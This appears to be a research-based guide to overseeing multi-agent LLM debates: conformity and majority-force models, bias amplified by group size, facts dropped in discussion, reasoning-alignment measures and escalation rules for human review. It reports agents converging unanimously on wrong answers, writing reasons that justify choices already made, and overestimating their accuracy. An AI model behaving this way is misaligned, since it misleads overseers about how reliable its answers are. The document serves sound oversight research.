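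An average opinion of 0.86 means that 93% of the agents support one option, so the group largely agrees but is not unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of *N* agents quickly becomes unanimous only if β is above roughly (ln *N*)/2, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that, unanimity takes longer because it depends on a rare series of chance changes in opinion. Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while groups of 50 Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents did so in none.

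These thresholds apply to large groups. Five agents that each choose by tossing a coin will all agree about 6% of the time, so a small group can be unanimous without any majority force.

An overseer can estimate β without running a debate, by showing invented lists of peers' answers to an agent. If the agent joins a 60 to 40 majority 70% of the time, then tanh(0.2β) = 0.4 and β is about 2.1. A list split 50 to 50 has no majority to follow, so any consistent preference must come from the model or the question.

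Groups with a high β always agreed unanimously on "k" or "z", although neither option had anything in its favour. So agents may also agree unanimously in other cases without good reasons.

### Changing the number of agents

For most of the models, majority force fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could coordinate reliably only up to about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, majority force was still well above the threshold for coordination at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models could generally coordinate in larger groups.

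Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the limit comes from reading long lists of opinions. Itkin repeated the measurement with six models, and all of them followed a clear 75 to 25 majority in groups of any size. Only narrow majorities became harder to follow as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, its majority force no longer fell as the group grew. For the newer models Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, it didn't fall even without the totals.

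One of Itkin's controls complicates this explanation. When GPT-4o only had to say which opinion was more common, it did no worse with longer lists. De Marzo and colleagues also found that length had little effect in simple counting tasks. So GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when that is the whole task, but it seems not to do so reliably when it has to choose which opinion to support.

The estimated sizes are also uncertain. Itkin's limit for GPT-4o is about 900 agents, more than ten times De Marzo and colleagues' figure, partly because Itkin looked for the point where β falls to 1 rather than to the stricter (ln *N*)/2. An overseer should treat neither as a safe maximum. Developers should keep the format the same when they change the group's size. If they replace a long list with a short tally, agents may follow narrow majorities more closely, and the group may agree more without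 having better reasons.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game in populations of many sizes. The agents chose between pairs of words such as "short" and "tall", using choice probabilities extracted from each model for every possible memory of recent encounters. As the population grew, it became more predictable which word would win.

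Individual GPT-4o agents showed no clear preference between "White" and "African". Populations of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, populations of 10 in 72.0%, and populations of 100 in 98.1%. Populations of 1,000 almost always settled on "African".

Condorcet's jury theorem helps to explain the pattern if we replace each voter's accuracy with each agent's bias. Suppose each agent is slightly biased towards one word and chooses it 55% of the time. A majority of 3 independent agents favours that word 57% of the time, a majority of 101 does so 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so 99.9% of the time. Chance early choices can make the other word win in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the slight bias decides the outcome. The real agents were more complicated, because their bias could emerge only after several encounters.

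Interaction can reverse a preference. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama 3.1 agents and small populations preferred "straight", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The population size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In two cases, large Llama populations stopped reaching agreement.

De Marzo and colleagues' agents read the opinions of the whole group, so each extra member made the prompt longer. An agent in the naming game sees only its last five encounters, however large the population is. Adding agents can therefore be several different tests, and the overseer has to say whether each agent also reads more as the group grows.

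A small shared bias could lead 1,000 agents to the same answer in each of ten reruns, which an overseer may misread as ten confirmations. Repeating the test with five or ten agents can show whether the preference is strong or whether the group's size has magnified a weak one.

### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adds bias to the majority-force equation. The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For two options, and ignoring chance differences between runs, the average opinion in the next round is

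*m*(next) = tanh((λ*zm* + *b*) / *T*),

where λ is how strongly an agent conforms, *z* is the number of peers it reads, *b* is its bias and *T* is the temperature. The combination λ*z*/*T* plays the role of β, so a lower temperature means a stronger majority force.

Suppose λ*z* = 1, with a slight bias of *b* = 0.05 towards one option. At a temperature of 2, an agent that sees its peers evenly split picks the favoured option 51% of the time, and after many rounds 52% of the group supports it. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent picks it 55% of the time, but 98% of the group ends up supporting it. The same bias produces near-unanimity at the lower temperature because agents follow each other more closely.

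Okawa saw this in two realistic tasks. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano put together share portfolios, and six copies of GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the better response. At low temperatures, the GPT-4.1 Nano agents converged on American shares and earned lower returns. The GPT-3.5 agents converged on favouring GPT-3.5's responses and agreed less often with human judges. In both tasks, the biased consensus formed within one or two rounds and was weaker at higher temperatures.

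The transition is gradual in practice because debates usually have only three to ten agents. It may also depend on the model. De Marzo and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and found no substantial difference in how agents followed the majority. An overseer can vary the temperature as another disturbance but should not rely on it to correct agreement on a wrong answer, and random choices can also break up agreement on a right one.

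Mixing models also weakened the bias. In groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, Okawa artificially pushed the agents towards one or the other of two symbols. The final average opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents were copies of one model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 when the group combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Giving copies of one model different temperatures reduced bias in the investment and judging tasks, and improved performance.

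The experiments with symbols had no correct answer, so Okawa counted every leaning towards one option as bias. For a question with a right answer, the equation has another term that pulls agents towards that answer. The same feedback then helps the group whenever this pull is stronger than the bias, but a nearly unanimous result looks the same whichever is stronger.

### Telling good reasons from shared bias

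Okawa also uses the equation to estimate conformity and bias from how the average opinion changes between rounds. This helps separate conformity from bias, two of the three causes of a robust answer, because conformity determines how much agents react to a majority and bias determines which way they lean without one. It does not separate bias from good reasons, since both pull agents towards the same answer wherever they start.

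Changing how the agents are connected won't necessarily distinguish brittle agreement from stable consensus either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that, for four of the eight models tested, populations of agents reliably reached confident agreement on false claims however the researchers connected them.

A better test changes the facts so that the right answer changes. For the gym group, the overseer can delete the clause that waives the fee and run the debate again, then separately restart the original debate with every agent on "fee". In idealised form, the results would be:

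| Why the gym group answers "no fee" | Restart with every agent on "fee" | Delete the clause that waives the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Returns to "no fee" | Changes to "fee" |
| Shared bias | Returns to "no fee" | Keeps "no fee" |
| Plain conformity | Stays on "fee" | Follows the opening majority |

Real groups will often show a mixture. For example, agents may follow the majority until someone quotes the clause, or they may read the contract correctly but need stronger evidence for "fee" than for "no fee".

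Changing the facts can also expose the software group's mistake of counting the notice period from the day the customer sends the letter. The original contract counts from the day the letter arrives, which makes "fee" the right answer. If the overseer rewrites the contract to count from the day the letter is sent, the right answer becomes "no fee", but the group answers "no fee" to both versions. Software can generate many such edits, but someone has to work out which ones should change the answer, and a person who reads the contract closely enough to do that may find the mistake without the test.

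## Checking whether agents share facts and reasons as well as an answer

Agents can agree on an answer while disagreeing about why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* illustrates this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One writes that atropine stimulates β1-adrenergic receptors in the heart, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Atropine is the right drug, but only the second explanation is correct.

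### Measuring how well the reasons match

The atropine case is an invented illustration. To look for similar mismatches in real debates, the paper introduces a measure called CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment). It compares only the agents that voted for the winning answer:

1. Split each agent's response into steps, using its numbered points or, failing that, its sentences.
2. Score every step of one agent against every step of another. If a model trained to detect contradictions gives a probability above 70% that two steps conflict, the score is −1. Otherwise it is the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Steps with much the same content score close to 1.
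3. Match each step with whichever of the other agent's steps gives the highest score.
4. Average these best scores over each agent's steps, then over the two agents, then over all agreeing pairs. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose agent A gives two steps and agent B gives three, with these scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.7 |

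A's best scores are 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.80. B's are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.67. The pair scores about 0.73, or 0.87 after rescaling. A2 flatly contradicts B2, but this does not affect the result because both steps have a better match elsewhere. The published formula counts a contradiction only if a step conflicts with everything the other agent wrote.

The paper reports CARA results for three copies of Qwen2.5-72B that debated for one round. The questions came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each, and MedThink-Bench, whose questions have up to ten. The table also includes a structured format, described below.

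| Questions and format | Contradictions before debate | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary debate | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| MedQA, structured format | 11.7% | 9.8% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, structured format | 13.7% | 12.7% | 0.836 | 0.914 |

After ordinary debate, accuracy hardly changed. Agents that agreed contradicted each other less, but their reasoning also had less in common. According to the paper, this is because agents delete the claims their peers dispute without replacing them with shared ones.

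The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. CARA has to skip the roughly 15% of questions that debate left without a majority answer. On the deliberately extreme assumption that every skipped question was wholly contradictory, the contradiction rates after debate would be 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than the 10.8% and 16.1% for agents that only voted. If the skipped questions instead had the same contradiction rate as the voting agents, the fall would remain. Skipping these questions casts less doubt on the lower similarity, because they were harder and the agents' reasons probably matched even less on them. On MedQA, though, the combined score was practically the same after debate as for voting alone (0.892 and 0.895).

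CARA also gives high scores to pairs of agents that chose different answers (between 0.83 and 0.95), because medical explanations share so much vocabulary. Three raters with medical training judged 50 pairs of agreeing agents, and their ratings correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26). All 50 pairs had high CARA scores, which limits how strong the correlation could be, but an overseer should not treat a score of 0.9 as proof of shared reasoning.

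### Making agents name their grounds

The structured format requires agents to write each step as a *claim* and a *ground*. The claim is a single statement that could turn out false, and the ground is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. In the debate round, agents also take a *stance* (agree, disagree or extend) on specific claims by their peers. An agent that disagrees must give its own ground. For example, an agent might claim that a patient has diabetes and cite two fasting glucose readings above the diagnostic limit as its ground. It might also disagree with a peer's claim that the patient should start insulin. The prompt also forbids agents from changing their answers merely because others disagree.

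Debate in this format made the agents' reasoning more similar but did not make their answers more accurate. Qwen's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than a plain vote's on both sets of questions, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 6 points lower on 100 questions. All three differences could be due to chance.

The format might raise the similarity score just by making agents write alike. In the paper, removing the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" and rescoring the responses shrank the format's advantage by only 6% to 10%. But the labels are not the only source of similar wording. An agent that agrees with a peer's claim about kidney function has to mention kidney function, so its steps will resemble its peer's even if it has checked nothing.

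Other evidence suggests that the improvement is partly real. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the structured reasoning as better aligned (4.86 out of 5, compared with 4.50). When agents voted without talking, their reasoning covered 88.8% of the points in experts' own solutions. Coverage fell to 80.2% after ordinary debate, but only to 85.6% after structured debate.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

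In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of loss fact by fact. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question that people could reasonably dispute. GPT-5 broke each case into short factual statements, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per story, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the case. When human annotators had to pick the critical fact out of two, they agreed with GPT-5's labels 77% of the time, so some of the labels are debatable.

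Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, yes or no. It wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts, then revised it over three rounds after reading other agents' posts. GPT-5 recorded which facts each post still expressed. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned at the end. In a chain, each agent reads only its immediate neighbours' posts.

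| Model | Dilemmas, everyone reads everyone | Dilemmas, chain | News, everyone reads everyone | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

At worst, about 72% of the critical facts disappeared from the discussion while the agents' positions moved closer together. Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. In a control on the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's and lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion.

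GPT-4.1 may have lost more facts because it tends to write briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked the models what 100 news articles were about, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. Mixing the three models preserved 59.8% of critical facts on the news stories, close to the 56% they preserved on average separately, so mixing them may have added little.

The paper also reports how well each agent kept its own facts, with losses of up to 85%, but that figure is harder to interpret. The score is the number of starting facts an agent kept, divided by the number of facts it either started with or mentioned later, so learning a fact from a peer lowers it. In one discussion, an agent started with six facts, kept two and picked up one from its peers. Its score was 2/7, or 28.6%, although it had kept a third of its original facts.

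After the opening post, an agent's prompt contained its own last post and those of the peers it could read, but not the original list of facts. The prompt told agents to keep the facts they knew, but once a fact was missing from every post in an agent's prompt, the agent could not look it up again. Agents that read a contract in every round could look up missing facts. Agents should therefore lose fewer facts if the source stays in the prompt, or if they maintain a shared list of evidence, as Wan and colleagues suggest. Neither measure helps with facts that an agent never mentions, which was the main problem in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks.

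Wan and colleagues also argue that the discussions mostly led agents back to the model's prior. The final majority matched the answer the model gave alone in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who read whom. But the model had the complete background when it answered alone, so a match could also mean that the discussion reached the answer the full evidence supports. Restarting discussions from opposite positions is a better test of the prior.

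### When dropping facts is harmless

Every useful summary leaves something out. The gym group can safely stop mentioning the gym's address, but if it stops mentioning that the customer has moved house, nobody can check whether the fee waiver applies.

Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the facts that at least one agent still mentioned would seriously mislead a reader about the case. The answer was yes for 31% of dilemmas and 34% of news stories after one round, and for 64.5% and 58.4% after three. The number of surviving facts explained only a small part of this (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.31), so which facts survive must also matter. Discussions tended to keep general statements and lose specific ones. The test doesn't show how often GPT-5 would call a good summary of the same length misleading.

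Another test used dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed and which the model judged correctly when it had every fact. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong on 19.2% of them. Lost facts may have caused these errors, but the agents in these discussions normally start with incomplete evidence and assigned positions, which could also explain some of them.

An overseer can test more directly whether the lost facts matter by giving one fresh copy of the model the original material and another only the facts still present at the end of the discussion. Each copy answers the question several times. If the two copies' answers differ, the discussion lost something that affects the answer. If they match, the omissions were probably harmless for this question, although a related question might depend on one of the missing facts.

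### Tracking who moved whom

A transcript also shows who changed position and in which direction. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) turned these changes into several measures for debates on city planning and politics, which have no answer key. In each round, agents state a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a judge model scores their reasoning from 0 to 1.

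*Responsiveness* measures how often an agent moves closer to the average position its peers held in the previous round. *Influence* measures how often other agents move closer to the position that a given agent held. Both give more weight to moves with better reasoning. If *pₐ* is agent *a*'s share of all the influence in a group of *A* agents, then

influence asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ *pₐ* ln *pₐ*) / ln *A*.

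The measure is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. For three agents with shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, it is 1 − 0.868/1.099, or about 0.21.

The measures respond to the faults they are meant to detect. When Pitre and colleagues made one agent dominate the debate, the score for evenly spread influence fell by 83%, while three other measures fell by 26% to 34%. When agents ignored each other, the responsiveness score fell by 79%.

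When annotators compared pairs of debates, they preferred the one with more evenly spread influence in 65% to 76% of cases. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice only slightly better than chance (51% to 57%). Some of this preference for evenly spread influence was to be expected, because the instructions asked annotators to consider responsiveness and fairness of influence.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the researchers looked at debates that began with a wrong majority. Debates with high scores on the measures ended with the right answer 74% of the time, and those with low scores 40%. Part of that gap probably comes from how one of the measures, engagement, is scored. It counts well-argued changes of answer, and a group can hardly recover from a wrong majority unless agents change their answers.

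None of these measures can show that an argument caused a change, because the design has no control without peers and the judge's score for an agent's reasoning only roughly separates persuasion from conformity. High asymmetry isn't always a fault. In the gym group, one agent found the decisive clause and the others followed, which is how a debate should work when one agent knows something the others don't. Pitre and colleagues designed the measure for debates in which every participant should have an equal say. In other debates, it is most useful for finding the message that moved the group, so that the overseer can check it.

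### Whether different reasons are a good sign

Researchers disagree about what it means when agents reach the same answer for different reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* classifies "complementary reasoning", in which agents reason differently without contradicting each other, as a severe failure. Of the 50 correct answers with the lowest CARA scores after ordinary debate, it placed 23 in this class on MedQA and 18 on MedThink-Bench.

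Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, take the opposite view. They had five agents, all copies of one model, decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 online comments. Each agent's prompt emphasised a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers then sorted the comments by whether the agents agreed and whether their explanations were similar. For each comment, they also looked up how much human annotators had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

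| | Similar explanations | Different explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed | 0.638 (24 comments) | 0.351 (118 comments) |
| Agents disagreed | 0.782 (76 comments) | 0.751 (382 comments) |

People disagreed least about the comments where agents reached the same decision but explained it differently. Wawer and Chudziak read this as a sign of robustness, since a decision supported from several points of view doesn't depend on any one of them. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), they tested 1,000 comments from the same collection and found nearly the same levels of human disagreement when agents agreed, 0.34 with different explanations and 0.59 with similar ones. The ordering also held with two other models.

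This is decent evidence that agreement across perspectives identifies uncontroversial comments, but people can agree on a wrong decision. The agents agreed and gave similar explanations on only 24 comments in the first study and 41 in the second. The prompts also gave the agents different concerns to write about, which partly accounts for their different explanations. When all five agents had the same prompt, sorting comments by the agents' explanations no longer helped predict which ones people would dispute.

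A small experiment with images suggests the opposite. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked three different vision models to answer questions about pictures and mark the areas that supported their answers. When all three agreed, they were right on 92 of 107 questions (86.0%) if they had marked the same areas, and on 66 of 85 (77.6%) if they had not. The gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it may arise because most such questions concern one particular detail, so a model that looks elsewhere has probably missed it. A comment, by contrast, can break several rules at once, so models that cite different rules may all be right.

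*HCP-MAD* (2026) relies on a different kind of independence. It ends a debate early when two agents agree before reading each other's work and use different models or ways of reasoning. It doesn't compare their reasons, so it would accept two of the atropine answers.

Much of the dispute comes from treating all differences between reasons alike. The atropine explanations are incompatible, so at least two of the agents are wrong about the drug and reached the right answer partly by luck. Compatible reasons can each be sufficient alone, or they can all be necessary. Suppose a customer has two possible grounds for cancelling a contract without a fee, and each is sound with probability 80%, independently of the other. If either ground is enough, the answer is supported with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If the contract requires both, the probability is 0.8², or 64%. A similarity score cannot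 distinguish these cases, but a person reading the two explanations often can.

An agent may write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, as Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge about their own agents' explanations. So besides reading the explanations, the overseer needs to test what the agents do when a reason no longer applies.

### Changing a fact that only one reason needs

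Suppose a gym contract waives the cancellation fee for customers who move house, and also for anyone who cancels within 14 days of signing. Five agents answer "no fee". Three cite the customer's move, and the other two point out that the customer signed ten days ago. The overseer changes the signing date to 40 days ago and asks each agent again separately, so that none can copy another.

| What the agents do | Likely explanation |
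|---|---|
| Only the two that cited the date switch to "fee" | The agents relied on the reasons they gave |
| All five switch | All of them relied on the date, or they react to any edit |
| Nobody switches | The two fell back on the move, or the date never mattered to them |

Two more edits help with the ambiguous rows. Changing something irrelevant, such as the gym's address, shows whether the agents react to any edit at all. Removing both the recent date and the move makes "fee" the right answer, so an agent that still answers "no fee" is relying on neither reason. Each version needs several runs to rule out chance.

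In the first row, the two agents that switch are now wrong, because the move still waives the fee. Two separate reasons supported the original agreement, but those two agents had only one of them. They would disagree with the others on the next contract where the customer moved house after the 14 days had passed.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for similar edits to single steps in mathematical solutions, but reports no results. The most useful rules apply directly here. An edit should change only one claim and must not hint at the expected answer. Checkers who did not write the edit have to approve it. The tester writes down the predicted change before asking, because otherwise it is easy to find an explanation for whatever the agents do.

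The same approach would show that the atropine agents agree for different reasons. Atropine blocks the nerve signals that slow the heart, so it usually fails to speed up a transplanted heart, whose nerves surgeons have cut. If the overseer adds a heart transplant to the patient's history, the agent that gave the correct mechanism has a reason to choose another drug, but the agent that thinks atropine stimulates the heart directly does not. Finding an edit like this takes some medical knowledge, but the structured format makes it easier because each ground names the fact or mechanism that the claim depends on.

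## Deciding whether to act on an agreement

After testing the agents' agreement, an overseer must choose between acting on their answer and *escalation*, which means passing the case to a human. Acting on every unanimous answer would be risky. In *From Debate to Decision*, three different models debated 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects, from law to mathematics. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up unanimously wrong. The paper proposes a decision rule, Conformal Social Choice, that uses the probability the agents give to each possible answer instead of counting their votes.

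### Turning stated probabilities into a decision

The rule has four steps:

1. Each agent states a probability for every possible answer.
2. Software averages the agents' probabilities for each answer.
3. Before using the system, the overseer runs the same debate on questions with known answers and notes the average probability that the agents gave to each right answer. These figures determine a cut-off.
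4. On a new question, software keeps every answer whose average probability reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it escalates the case along with the list. If none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

Step 3 uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for building sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the overseer has 19 past contracts with known answers and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The three lowest average probabilities that the agents gave to the right answers were 0.08, 0.20 and 0.31. The cut-off is the second lowest, 0.20. If the new contract is like the old ones, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of taking one of the bottom two and falling below the cut-off. With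 *n* known answers and an acceptable miss rate α, the cut-off is the *k*th lowest probability, where *k* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down.

Three agents then read the new contract:

| | No fee | Reduced fee | Full fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Agent 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

All three agents favour "no fee", but "full fee" also reaches the cut-off, so the system escalates. If Agent 3 had answered 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the average for "full fee" would have been 0.15, and the system would have acted on "no fee".

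### How many wrong agreements the rule caught

The experiment used half of the questions to set the cut-offs, with a target of 95%, and the other half to test them. After the last round, the agents were unanimously wrong on 586 of the test questions, including some on which they had agreed from the start. The rule flagged 480 of these (81.9%) by leaving more than one answer in the set. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents were unanimously right. It would have sent 39% of all unanimous answers to a person. Among the remaining unanimous answers, the error rate was about 4.3%, compared with 14.6% among all of them.

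The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Cut-off | Wrong agreements flagged | Right agreements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.003 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 0.008 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 0.005 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Chemistry | 0.010 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.260 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The cut-off for law is so low because, on about one law question in 20, the agents gave the right answer a probability below 0.3%. An answer therefore needs almost no support to stay in the set, and nearly every case goes to a person. In mathematics, the agents were usually right, but they were also very confident when wrong, so the rule missed 31 of 35 wrong agreements.

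Much simpler rules flagged about as many errors. One rule, which requires no known answers, is to act only if the leading answer's average probability is at least 95%. It flagged 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones. In mathematics, it flagged 60.0% of wrong agreements. Two thresholds tuned on known answers flagged 79.7% and 80.0% of wrong agreements overall. Unlike these rules, the conformal rule gives the reviewer a list of plausible answers and a guarantee about that list.

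At a round chosen in advance, the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. In the experiment, the actual rates ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%. The guarantee does not apply to any single case, or to the group of cases on which the system acts. Suppose the sets miss the right answer on 5 of 100 questions, and the system acts on 20 of the 100. If all five misses are among those 20, a quarter of its actions are wrong even though the guarantee holds.

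An overseer who wants to limit the error rate among accepted answers needs a different calculation to set the acceptance threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each possible threshold from questions with known answers, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive threshold whose total is within the limit.

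The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with only one answer left, because the data then determine which round counts. In the experiment, when such a system stopped before the last round, it was still right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. But it settled only 6.2% of law questions.

A stricter guarantee doesn't solve the problem. With a 99% target, the sets for law questions contained an average of 9.2 of the ten options by the last round. Debate had made the agents more confident in their wrong answers as well, which pushed the cut-off almost to zero.

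### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review

How much risk to accept depends on what a mistake costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the expected cost of acting with that of escalating for review. If a review costs 20 and an uncaught error costs 500, the expected cost of acting is 500 multiplied by the chance of error. The overseer should therefore escalate when that chance is above 20/500, or 4%.

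This assumes a reviewer who never makes mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer is wrong on 2% of cases, a review costs 20 + 0.02 × 500 = 30, and the limit rises to 6%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also allows different mistakes to have different costs. If wrongly promising a free cancellation costs more than wrongly warning of a fee, "no fee" needs a stricter limit than "fee".

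At these prices, whether the conformal rule is cheaper than reviewing every answer depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Acting on every unanimous answer would cost an average of 73 per case. Reviewing only the flagged answers would cost about 21, slightly more than the 20 it would cost to have a perfect reviewer check everything. With a reviewer who errs 2% of the time, the conformal rule is cheaper, at about 25 compared with 30 for checking everything. An overseer should compare these costs before building anything elaborate.

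Estimates of the chance of error shouldn't rely on the agents' own confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. They also differed in how much risk they took. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the prompt indicated an accuracy of about 53%, while GPT-5-nano held back until about 91%. It is safer to set the limit for escalation in software than to let the agents decide when to escalate.

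The share of agents that agree is not a reliable estimate of how likely their answer is to be right, either. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found that groups with the same vote share can differ in accuracy depending on how their agents communicated. They trained a model to estimate confidence from the links between agents as well as their votes. Given one right and one wrong group answer, the model ranked the right one higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for vote share. Comparing each debate with a matched run without communication contributed only 0.6 points of that gain.

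### Running the tests in order of cost

An overseer can refine the estimate for a particular case with the tests from the earlier sections. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and stop once the decision is clear. The table assumes five agents.

| Test | Extra calls | Reassuring result and next step | Warning sign and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the round-0 answers | 0 | The agents agreed before talking. Check for errors they may share. | The vote was split. Keep testing, or escalate if errors are expensive. |
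| Ask privately | 5 | Private and public answers match. Find out whether peers changed both. | An agent answers differently. Ask it again and read its reason. |
| Run the no-peer control | 5 | Agents reach the final answer alone. Test for a shared bias. | Agents keep their old answers. Find out whether facts or the majority moved them. |
| Add two rounds | 10 | The answer lasts. Give this little weight and continue. | The answer changes. Treat the agreement as transient and escalate. |
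| Restart for two rounds from reversed positions | 10 | The same answer returns. Check whether evidence or bias explains it. | The group follows its new majority. Disregard the vote count and escalate. |
| Inspect the reasons | A reader's time | The decisive fact matches the source. Act if the estimated risk is below the limit. | A reason is missing or false. Escalate and point the reviewer to it. |

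If there is a cheap outside check, such as running a program or looking up a clause, it should come before all of these.

Saving the round-0 answers takes no extra work, and there is good evidence that they are useful. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether programs were correct. On the 291 programs with readable answers in every round, the majority was wrong 24 times before discussion, and the vote was split in 16 of those cases. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong 22 times, and the vote was unanimous in all 22. The final votes alone did not show the earlier disagreement that could have warned of an error.

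Asking the models to look again, with no peers, accounted for most of this. On a matched set of 280 programs, it raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four-fifths of the rise from full debate. Agreement in a no-peer control is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Shu advises running any outside check before the models take a second look.

The next step is to question the agents privately, because public votes can hide dissent, as they did in YS's experiment. The no-peer control then shows how much the discussion contributed. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than having agents reconsider alone did.

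The same paper gives a reason to check facts rather than rely on the agents' arguments. Researchers interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one when interrupted. The figure was 22.3% for agents that changed their answer when reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers may therefore justify a choice they have already made. In *The Consistency Illusion*, 5.0% of the agreeing agents' responses after ordinary debate on one set of questions contained no reasoning steps, compared with 0.3% when agents had to name a ground for each claim.

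### A case with conflicting results

Suppose five copies of one model read a broadband contract to decide whether a customer may cancel without a fee. In round 0, Agents 1, 2 and 3 answer "no fee" and Agents 4 and 5 answer "fee". Two rounds later, all five answer "no fee". This has taken 15 calls. The overseer then spends 30 more on the tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Private questions (5 calls) | Agents 1 to 4 answer "no fee", Agent 5 answers "fee" |
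| No-peer control (5 calls) | Agent 4 switches to "no fee", the others keep their round-0 answers |
| Two more rounds (10 calls) | 5 to 0 for "no fee" both times |
| Two-round restart with "fee" ahead 3 to 2 (10 calls) | 5 to 0 for "fee" |

The extra rounds and most of the private answers favour "no fee", but the restart gives the opposite answer. The restart should count for more than the extra rounds, because a unanimous group tends to repeat its answer, right or wrong. The restart result suggests that these agents adopt whichever answer starts out ahead.

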